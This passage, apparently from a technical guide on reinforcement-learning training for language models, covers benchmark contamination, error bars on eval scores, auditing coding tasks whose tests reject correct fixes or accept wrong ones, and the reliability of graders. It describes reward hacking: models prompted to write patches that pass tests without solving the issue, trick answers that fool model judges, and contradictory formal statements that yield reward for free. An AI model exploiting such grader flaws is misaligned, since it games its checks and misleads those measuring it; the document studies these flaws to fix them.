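Contamination can make a useless reward look effective. Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose noticeably, while Llama's did not. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave the Qwen model steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had helped it retrieve memorized answers. Their evidence that the model had seen MATH-500 is strong, but their explanation of the gains is less certain, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model did about as well when they removed the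 chat formatting.

A leak is harder to detect when it happens during reinforcement learning. Many detectors look for text to which a model assigns unusually high probability. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this works for supervised training but not for reinforcement learning. Its alternative, Self-Critique, looks for signs that the model has settled on a narrow path of reasoning for a problem.

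However, a negative result from a detector is weak evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten methods, which could initially detect contamination from supervised training, but later GRPO training on clean problems could hide it. When an advanced model was contaminated with worked reasoning as the last stage of training, there was almost no evidence of it. It is safer to measure on tasks that did not exist when the model was trained, or that have never been public, such as a company's own support tickets.

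### How precise is a score?

Suppose a policy passes 240 of 400 held-out tasks, or 60%. Another 400 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference from the true rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the origin of much current practice, treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population of possible tasks. For scores of 0 or 1 and a pass rate p on n independent tasks,

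standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a 60% success rate on 400 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from about 55% to 65%.

| Tasks | Standard error at a 60% pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 points | ±13.6 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | ±9.6 points |
| 400 | 2.4 points | ±4.8 points |
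| 1,600 | 1.2 points | ±2.4 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Repeated attempts at each task also help, but less than adding tasks, because they average out only the chance variation in the policy's results on each task and not the variation from which tasks are in the set. In Miller's example, pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and making four attempts per task instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Using four times as many tasks with one attempt each would take the same number of attempts and cut the variance to a quarter. The designer should average the attempts on each task first and then calculate the error across tasks. Treating 400 tasks with four attempts each as 1,600 independent results would make the score look more precise than it is.

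A single run can give a misleading score for an agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) examined 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by three models and found that the same system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero still left a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the average score and make tasks all-or-nothing, so that repeated attempts no longer help.

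### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Most evaluations are run to find out whether one model is better than another. Suppose the old policy passes 240 of the 400 tasks and the new one passes 256, a gain of 4 points. If each had been tested on its own random set of 400 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points. The 95% interval would run from −2.7 to +10.7 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

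If both policies faced the same 400 tasks, the designer can compare them task by task. Suppose both pass 226 tasks, both fail 130, the new policy alone passes 30, and the old one alone passes 14. The standard error falls to 1.6 points, and the interval runs from +0.8 to +7.2 points. The same two scores now give reasonable evidence of an improvement, with no extra rollouts.

Pairing helps because models tend to find the same tasks hard. When the scores of two models have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller prints a reduction of one third, but the paper's formula gives one half.)

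*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the fact that only tasks on which the models disagree show which is better. If they disagree on a share d of n tasks, the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time is approximately

2.8 × √(d ÷ n)

In the example, d is 44/400 = 0.11, which gives 4.6 points. The evaluation would detect a true gap of 4 points only about two thirds of the time. Detecting a gap of 3 points 80% of the time would take nearly 1,000 tasks, and Miller calculates 969 in a similar example.

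The formula also explains why 20 to 50 tasks are enough at the start. If two early versions disagree on 30% of 50 tasks, the smallest detectable gap is about 22 points. Early fixes often have effects that large, but later ones rarely do.

Comparing many models makes it more likely that at least one difference will look real by chance. Six models make 15 pairs, and even if all six were equally good, testing every pair with a 5% false alarm rate would produce 0.75 false alarms on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. A team choosing among many checkpoints or settings needs the same correction.

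### The cost of related tasks

All these formulas assume independent tasks. Ten tasks from one repository are not independent, because a policy that misunderstands the project may fail all ten. With m tasks in each group and a correlation ρ between results in the same group, the variance is larger by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 400 tasks come from 40 repositories, ten from each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error grows from 2.4 to 4.1 points, and the 400 tasks give only as much precision as about 143 independent ones.

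On real benchmarks, treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the standard error. Miller found that accounting for how questions are grouped raised it from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages. When comparing two models, the designer should apply the correction to the differences between their scores on each task.

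Repeated attempts at the same task also form groups. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 editing tasks 13 times each, for 468 paired results per model. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 468 results carried about as much information as 38 independent ones, barely more than the number of tasks.

Splitting by source therefore has a drawback. A held-out set of 400 tasks from four repositories may measure performance on those four quite precisely, but it provides little evidence about performance on a fifth. For claims about new repositories, adding repositories is usually better than adding tasks from the same ones.

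### One success or every success

The average pass rate does not show how reliable a policy is. Two other measures do. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt at a task has a 75% chance of success, then for three attempts

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Pass@k is appropriate when one success is enough and there is a way to identify it, such as a test suite that picks out the working program. If every attempt matters, as with a support agent that gets one attempt per customer, pass^k is a better measure. The ordinary pass rate, pass@1, is usually right for a programming assistant that submits a single answer.

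Evaluators must calculate both measures for each task and then average them across tasks. A policy with a 75% chance of passing each task on any attempt has a pass^3 of 42%. Another that always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest has the same average pass rate but a pass^3 of 75%. Geng and colleagues saw large differences of this kind. Over three attempts at each of 85 tasks, Gemini passed some attempts and failed others on 33 tasks, while Astra did so on only eight.

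Estimating pass^k takes at least k attempts per task, and preferably more. The best estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts, drawn from those made, that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, 20 of the 56 possible sets of three qualify, which gives 36%. Cubing the observed 75% success rate instead gives 42%, and on average this shortcut overestimates the policy's reliability.

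## Finding and repairing tasks that are graded wrongly

Error bars measure random variation, so they don't show when a grader rejects good answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that no agent could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after corrections and a switch to agent software that constrained the model less.

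Better grading explains only part of that rise. Princeton University's leaderboard page, *Claude Code*, lists the model at 77.78% with the new software. According to the benchmark's own page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the team also fixed a few grading errors by hand. If the 77.78% predates those fixes, about 36 of the 53 points came from the software and 17 from the grading. That 17-point effect is still larger than most of the differences between models that people try to measure.

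Anthropic also describes a fault that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its own tasks. Under the instructions, agents had to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only those that exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal. Using that grader as the reward in training would teach a model to disregard instructions.

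### What the usual check misses

Most of the evidence about faulty tasks comes from software repair. A typical task is built from an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) and the pull request that resolved it, which contains a developer's fix and new tests. The policy sees the issue and the code but not the tests, and earns the reward only if every test passes. Most collections check only that the original code fails the tests and the developer's fix passes them, not whether the tests grade other patches correctly.

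Developers write these tests already knowing the fix, so the tests can depend on details that nobody could infer from the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another example, from the mathematics library sympy, the pull request fixed three bugs. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.

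OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked functions that the task description did not mention. The fault rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because OpenAI selected harder tasks, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. Three experts had already reviewed every task in 2024 to remove faults of this kind, so careful reading evidently misses many of them.

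A policy can still pass such a task if it has memorized the original fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not specify, and in its reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

### Checking each assertion by running another fix

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym before drawing their training sets from it. They examined each assertion, a single check within a test, such as a requirement that a function return a certain value. They looked only at tests that fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. The audit has four steps:

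1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every assertion alongside the issue and the relevant code, and judge whether it could reject a correct fix. They don't see how often any policy solves the task. If neither model objects to anything, the task passes.
2. If either model flags an assertion, each model writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the developer's fix in the suspect detail.
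3. Each model runs the tests on its own fix. The task counts as flawed if a flagged assertion rejects a fix that its author considers a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. If the models disagreed or were unsure in the first step, each reviews the other's fix and they debate the verdict. This step applied to 374 tasks and cleared 171 of them.

Of the 2,001 tasks that the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected some correct fix. About half of those verdicts involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them.

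Running the alternative fix proves that the tests reject it, but someone still has to judge whether it should pass. Two of the researchers therefore labelled a sample without seeing the models' verdicts. For 33 of 45 flagged assertions, both agreed that the issue and the code did not settle what the assertion required. They confirmed all eight from tasks the base model never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. Among 30 assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one researcher found three faulty and the other found one. The audit therefore seems to miss few faulty assertions but to raise too many flags, mainly on tasks that the base model sometimes solves.

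Running the models costs at least $1.30 per task, or at least $2,600 to audit 2,000 tasks. Skipping the alternative fixes would be cheaper. Claude's reading alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's on 95%, but nobody has tested whether training on tasks selected this way produces an equally good policy.

### Repairing the description or dropping the task

The simplest repair is to state the missing requirement. According to the issue in one SWE-Gym task, removing a nonexistent permission should raise a particular type of error. The test also requires an exact error message that the issue does not give. The base model failed all eight attempts. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence stating the message, the model passed seven of eight.

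The base model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight on 154 repaired tasks, while its average on 92 unchanged tasks that the team measured again stayed the same. This is good evidence that the missing information had been causing failures, but a repair can also make a task easier than intended. For example, in another task that went from zero passes to seven, the new requirement had to name the function that the test calls, which also told the model where to put the fix.

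Because of that risk, two models checked every repair for leaks of the solution, and each repaired task went through the audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed. The team dropped the tasks whose repairs failed. It also dropped tasks that could not be repaired by adding a requirement, such as those whose tests call a private function that exists only in the developer's fix.

The order of the questions matters too. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model audit 17,861 tasks from three collections. The model first checked whether the developer's fix solves the issue, then whether the tests grade what was requested in the issue, and only then whether the issue states everything the tests require. If it had started with the last question, it would have written every arbitrary test requirement into the issue, turning a request to fix a bug into a request to copy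 one particular implementation. The audit kept 7,500 tasks, 1,233 of them with a rewritten issue.

Human engineers applied a similar rule to SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Their review, with five engineers per task, found 249 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken. A separate review by investigator agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and in July its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation.

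In the repaired version, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a task's description must state every behaviour that the hidden tests check, but not how the developer implemented it. The engineers never changed a description to agree with a wrong test. When they edited a description in response to a flag, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix, had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests. Reviewing the 200 tasks that the project's own audits had flagged took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about two hours per task.

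| Fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or environment decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

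The 480 tasks in the table are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were necessarily graded wrongly. For 223 of them, the team changed only grading files, for instance to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The finished version has 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them, so nearly all are solvable, but a high score doesn't show whether the tests also reject wrong solutions.

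### Why a pass-rate filter keeps the harmful errors

A pass-rate filter takes much less work than an audit because it drops every task that the base model never solves, without anyone looking at the tests. Anthropic likewise treats a 0% pass rate over many attempts by a leading model as a likely sign of a broken task. The SWE-Gym audit supports this even for a small model with eight attempts per task. In its sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. The figures are 68% and 13% if we count only the faults that both models confirmed.

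The filter would remove 57 of the 142 flawed tasks in that sample (40%), but those 57 had almost no effect on training. GRPO learns only from mixed groups, in which some rollouts earn the reward and others don't, and the 57 tasks supplied 11.1% of all groups but only 0.9% of the mixed ones. The filter would keep the other 85 flawed tasks, which the model sometimes solved. Those supplied 19.5% of the mixed groups, or 12.2% counting only the faults that both models confirmed. The filter would therefore remove only 4% of the mixed groups that come from flawed tasks.

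One of the 85 comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The task is to add a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function, because a future version will stop accepting it. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence from the developer's fix. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded it differently. GRPO would push the policy away from those four as strongly as from a rollout that broke the function, so the policy would learn to guess or remember the original wording.

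A flawed task can also reward doing more than the user asked. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the user's issue asks for one function to return its results in pages, but a hidden test requires the same of a second function. Of 40 training rollouts, 30 made the requested change and failed only the test of the second function. The only rewarded rollout changed both functions.

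To find out how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues disabled the faulty assertions and reran the tests on failed rollouts. They could do this cleanly for 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, where 30% of the failed rollouts now passed. Of the 49 mixed groups, 26 contained at least one of these rollouts. In those 26 groups, training had pushed the policy away from a patch that failed only a check the audit considers unfair.

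### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, on several sets of 512 tasks. The audited set matched the original set in difficulty. For the filtered set, they replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved. They trained the model on each set three times, using a different random seed each time to vary chance elements such as the order of the tasks. The scores below are averages of the three runs.

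| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |

Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original tasks by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Training on the original tasks brought no improvement on SWE-bench Pro. The results of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but when each run's gains are averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen by chance one time in 20, so the evidence is fairly good, but more runs would strengthen it.

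The result for the filter is less certain because one of its three runs ended 5.7 points below the base model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filter's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's, so the filter may help a little. The audited set's lead over the filter is more robust, averaging 3.1 points and staying at 1.6 or more when any single run is left out.

Choosing between the sets by training reward would have led to the wrong choice. The filtered set had the highest average reward, 60.6%, compared with 57.8% for the audited set and 52.1% for the original. Removing hard tasks raises the average reward even if the policy learns nothing more from the remaining tasks.

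The audited tasks may have worked better because they contain fewer misleading groups or because their never-solved tasks are more likely to be solvable, and the experiment does not separate these effects. Never-solved tasks supplied 6.9% of the mixed groups in the audited set, compared with 2.6% in the original set. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired description, so the result mainly supports removing and replacing flawed tasks. It comes from one base model, one collection and runs of only 80 steps.

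Liu and colleagues found a gain with a smaller model and three collections. They compared the 7,500 tasks that passed their audit with 7,500 that failed it, and the passing set did better at all five points where they measured both. This was an easier test than a comparison with an unaudited collection, which would also contain good tasks.

### Finding wrong patches that pass

Tests can also accept wrong patches, and pass rates don't help find them. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different passing patches for the tasks in their audited set and found that at least 26% were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it changed behaviour shared by the original code and the developer's fix. Another 37% remained undecided, so the true share could be much higher. At every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of the passing patches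 were wrong.

An auditor can look for weak tests before training by asking a model to write patches that pass without solving the problem. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch by Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved differently from the developer's fix. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%, averaged over three runs. The rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests, so tests that seem sound today may prove weak when a stronger model is trained on them.

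A passing patch is evidence that a task is graded wrongly only if the patch has been checked and found to be wrong. When Rajan showed Sonnet 5.5 none of the developer's fix, 31% of its passing patches were the same as that fix. Rajan therefore compared the text of each patch with the developer's, then ran both on a set of inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

A patch that behaves differently from the developer's fix is not always wrong, because two good fixes can treat unusual inputs differently. If a patch counts as wrong only when it differs on an input that the issue describes, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 57.8% also depends on showing the model part of the developer's fix, which a policy in training would not see. Without it, the rate was 32.0%. The lower figures are a better guide to how often training would reward clearly wrong work.

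Liu and colleagues tested for both kinds of error by having their model write plausible but wrong patches from the issue alone, and correct patches that differed from the developer's. The tests were too loose on 30% of the 17,861 tasks, where they passed a wrong patch, and too strict on 17.6%, where they failed a correct one. The 30% is a minimum if the model judged its own patches correctly, because tests for other tasks may also pass wrong patches that the model didn't find.

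Expert repair can leave many weak tests in place. Rajan sampled 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and found that 23 accepted a wrong patch. The engineers who repaired the benchmark had concentrated on descriptions and grading software. Dan and colleagues report that they wrote no new tests and discarded the tasks whose tests they knew to be weak, so any weak tests that the review missed stayed in the benchmark.

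Models that are simply trying to solve the task submit fewer wrong patches than the tests would allow. Rajan checked 873 successful attempts from the data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. The figure was 5.4% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. These rates are well below the 26% in SWE-Gym, partly because Rajan counted only errors on inputs that the issue describes. The attempts in all three sets were recorded before any model was trained on them, so the rates could rise once a policy is rewarded for such patches.

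### Checking the new tests

Adding tests can strengthen a weak test suite, but models often write bad tests. Of the 105 repair tests in Rajan's study that ran to a clear result on the developer's fix, 61.9% rejected it. Adding these tests without checking them would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

Asking another model to check the tests was not much better. The model judged that many of them would block the wrong patch they targeted. Rajan was able to check 61 of these judgements by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. In one version of the procedure, the model reported that seven of eight weak tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. An auditor should therefore run each new test on both the developer's fix and the wrong patch, to confirm that it passes on the fix and fails on the wrong patch.

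Zhang and colleagues also required each new test to accept every other passing patch that they had not identified as wrong. This protects correct solutions that differ from the developer's, but it limits how much the tests can catch. The team added 493 new tests across 143 tasks. It added none to 81 other tasks with known wrong patches, usually because it had no other passing patch to check a new test against.

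The checking software needs checking as well. In some of Rajan's runs, the program read its target patches from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 patches were not the ones Rajan had verified. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests. Neither fault produced an error message. Rajan's rule is to stop the check if a patch does not apply in full, and to count a skipped test as a failure.

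### Do stronger tests train a better policy?

The two training experiments on this question seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained on their audited set with and without the 493 new tests, using three seeds each. With the new tests, the held-out score was 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Both differences were well within the variation between runs.

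The policy also learned little from the new tests. Its reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than without them, as one would expect from stricter grading. The reward fell by almost as much when the team applied the new tests to patches from the runs trained without them. The policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs compared.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report a clear gain. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks after their audit found those tests too loose, then trained one policy with the original tests and another with the new ones. The policy trained with stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. In related experiments, the team treats differences below about two points as noise. Each policy was trained only once. The policy trained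 with stronger tests led at every point where they measured both, but successive checkpoints of one run tend to rise and fall together, so this is weaker evidence than several runs would provide.

The amount of repair could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues strengthened every task, whereas Zhang and colleagues strengthened 28% of theirs and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. If the gain were proportional to the share of tasks strengthened, Zhang and colleagues would have gained about 1 point (28% of 3.6). With three runs per set, the 95% interval for the SWE-Gym difference on SWE-bench Verified is about ±2.4 points around the estimate, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. A training experiment on weak tests for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, also found almost no difference in held-out scores.

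Held-out scores may also understate the benefit, because the benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong patches. A policy that wrote fewer wrong patches could therefore get the same score as before. Settling this would require repeating the Arctic-SWE comparison over several seeds and grading the held-out patches with strengthened tests. Until then, a designer with a limited budget has better evidence for first removing tests that reject correct fixes, starting with the tasks the policy sometimes solves.

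## Choosing an automatic grader

Hidden tests work well for grading programs, but other tasks need other graders. The main kinds differ in what they check, how much they cost to run, and whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

| Grader | What it checks | Cost per rollout | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer and the reference have the same characters | Almost nothing | Rejects right answers written differently |
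| Symbolic or numeric equivalence | Whether the two expressions have the same value | Little | Rejects forms it cannot read |
| Hidden tests | Whether a program behaves correctly on chosen inputs | Running the program in a sealed environment | Errs both ways |
| Proof checker | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Running the checker | Accepts proofs of the wrong statement |
| Model with a reference | Whether the answer means the same as the reference | A model's verdict, sometimes with reasoning | Often accepts wrong answers |
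| Learned reward model | How good the response seems, as a number | One pass through a model | Depends on the pass mark |
| Model without a reference | Whether the response seems right | A model's verdict, usually with reasoning | Accepts plausible wrong answers |

The direction matters because a policy can learn to produce answers that a grader wrongly accepts, whereas wrong rejections mostly slow it down.

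### Comparing an answer with a key

Rule-based graders for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three of them on a strong open model's answers to problems from four training datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these closely matched the verdicts of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, was about 99% or more for each grader. Recall, the share of right answers that a grader accepted, averaged between 86% and 93%, but fell to between 35% and 58% on questions from subjects such as physics and finance.

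One grader rejected 45° because the reference was π/4. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that another rule-based grader had marked wrong and found that 38.5% were right. This is a share of the rejected answers, not the false negative rate, which is the share of all right answers that the grader rejects. Ordinary words in the answer or the reference caused the most errors, followed by formatting and notation.

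Many formatting failures come from trivial differences. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four common grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The Math-Verify library accepted 79.9% with its default settings and 53.8% with different settings. Spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the default settings, and fixing those alone would have raised acceptance to about 98.6%.

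These percentages don't show which grader would work best in a real training run. Xin tested each configuration only on the forms it is supposed to handle, and between half and two thirds of those rewrites changed only spacing and punctuation. A string-based grader came first in this test, while the most string-based of Huang and colleagues' three graders came last on real answers. They were different programs, but a grader's ranking also depends on the mix of answers it is tested on. The top grader in Xin's test still rejected a quarter of the rewrites involving fractions and decimals, the same problem as with 0.5 and 1/2.

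The method is worth copying because it needs no human labels:

1. Rewrite each reference answer without changing its meaning. Every rejection is a false negative.
2. Change the meaning, for instance by adding 1 to each number. Every acceptance is a false positive.
3. Count crashes separately from rejections. A grader that crashes on every wrong answer would otherwise look perfect at rejecting them.

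The second step exposed a fault in a grader that Xin built as a reference. The grader accepted numbers within 0.01% of the correct answer. When the correct answer was 9,999, it rejected an answer that was off by one. When the correct answer was 10,000, it accepted 10,001, because an error of one was then exactly 0.01%. It also accepted every off-by-one answer it judged for larger numbers. A designer should compare whole numbers exactly and use the tolerance only for measurements.

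The grader has to find the answer in the response before it can compare anything. Asking the model to put its final answer in a box helps only if the grader can extract boxed answers. Across Xin's four configurations, acceptance of boxed answers ranged from 0% to 75.1%.

### What a proof checker certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof, which makes Lean the most reliable grader in the table, but only for the formal statement the kernel receives. Somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel cannot check the translation.

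In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) found several ways that formalizing a problem can go wrong. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the equality cases. Lean's arithmetic can also change a problem's meaning, because Lean defines both 2 − 3 and division by zero as 0 for the natural numbers.

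The worst case is a statement whose assumptions contradict one another. One formal problem about a repeating sequence assumed that no number smaller than N was a period. Zero is smaller than N, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so nothing could satisfy the assumption. Since anything can be proved from a contradiction, a policy could earn the reward without solving the intended problem. Other statements are false as written, so no policy can earn a reward on them.

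Across 13 versions of five benchmarks, automated checks raised 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them mechanically. Several versions share the same problems, so the same fault can be counted more than once. Automatically translating ordinary answers into Lean adds more risk. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that does this and then proves the translated answers. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

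The software around the kernel can also cause errors. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a valid proof, and at least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using a patched version, listing the axioms that each proof relies on, and banning a shortcut that requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. For training, the designer should also have a mathematician compare a sample of formal statements with the originals.

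### Language models as graders

A model judge can recognise that 45° equals π/4 without a rule for it, but it also accepts more wrong answers than a rule-based grader. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues measured 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for a model judge on MATH-500, compared with no false positives and 10.4% false negatives for a rule-based grader. Answers to competition problems are mostly short expressions, which suit rules. A model judge should be more useful where answers contain words or units.

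A learned reward model returns a score, so a designer who wants right-or-wrong rewards has to choose a pass mark. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) sets one, then estimates both error rates on a small calibration set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One of its reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Lowering the pass mark would let through more right answers but also more wrong ones. The wrong answers in that set were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

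Without a reference answer, a grader has to work out for itself whether a response is right. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model checking its own answers to olympiad problems flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, though nearly all the answers it flagged were wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe another judge that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, where a policy has most to learn, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

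Some judges approve answers with almost no content. Gupta and Joshi report tests by Zhao and colleagues in which the "answer" was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick answer, Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2%. The teams used different tricks and prompts, and in one of their prompts Huang and colleagues told the judge to reject nonsense. A published error rate therefore applies to a model used with a particular prompt, and a designer should test the exact model and prompt that will supply the reward.

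A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists trick answers. Huang and colleagues compared judges on answers the rules had rejected, and a fine-tuned model called general-verifier was the most accurate overall. Yet it accepted up to 28.5% of some kinds of trick answer. Two versions of xVerify, which give verdicts without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the main kinds. Huang and colleagues think that trick answers work partly by steering the judge's reasoning. That's plausible, but both xVerify versions come from one family with its own training data, so the lack of reasoning may not fully explain their resistance.

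### A rule first, then a model

Since rules reject some right answers and models can recognise many of them, a common design sends only the rule's rejections to a model. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right, and a rule accepts 540 of those and no wrong ones. The model then grades the remaining 60 right answers and 400 wrong ones. With the error rates of the MATH-500 judge, it would accept 50 of the right answers and 134 of the wrong ones. With a false positive rate of 2%, it would accept only 8 of the wrong ones.

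Running the rule first saves time and protects the 540, but it doesn't reduce the model's false positives, because every wrong answer still reaches the model. Requiring both graders to accept an answer would reduce false positives, but it would also exclude any correct answer that either one rejects.

Xu and colleagues built their second stage, TinyV, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them right answers, to output only "True" or "False". Adding TinyV to the rule raised the average scores of two trained policies by 2.6 and 2.8 points and added 6% to the training time.

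| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

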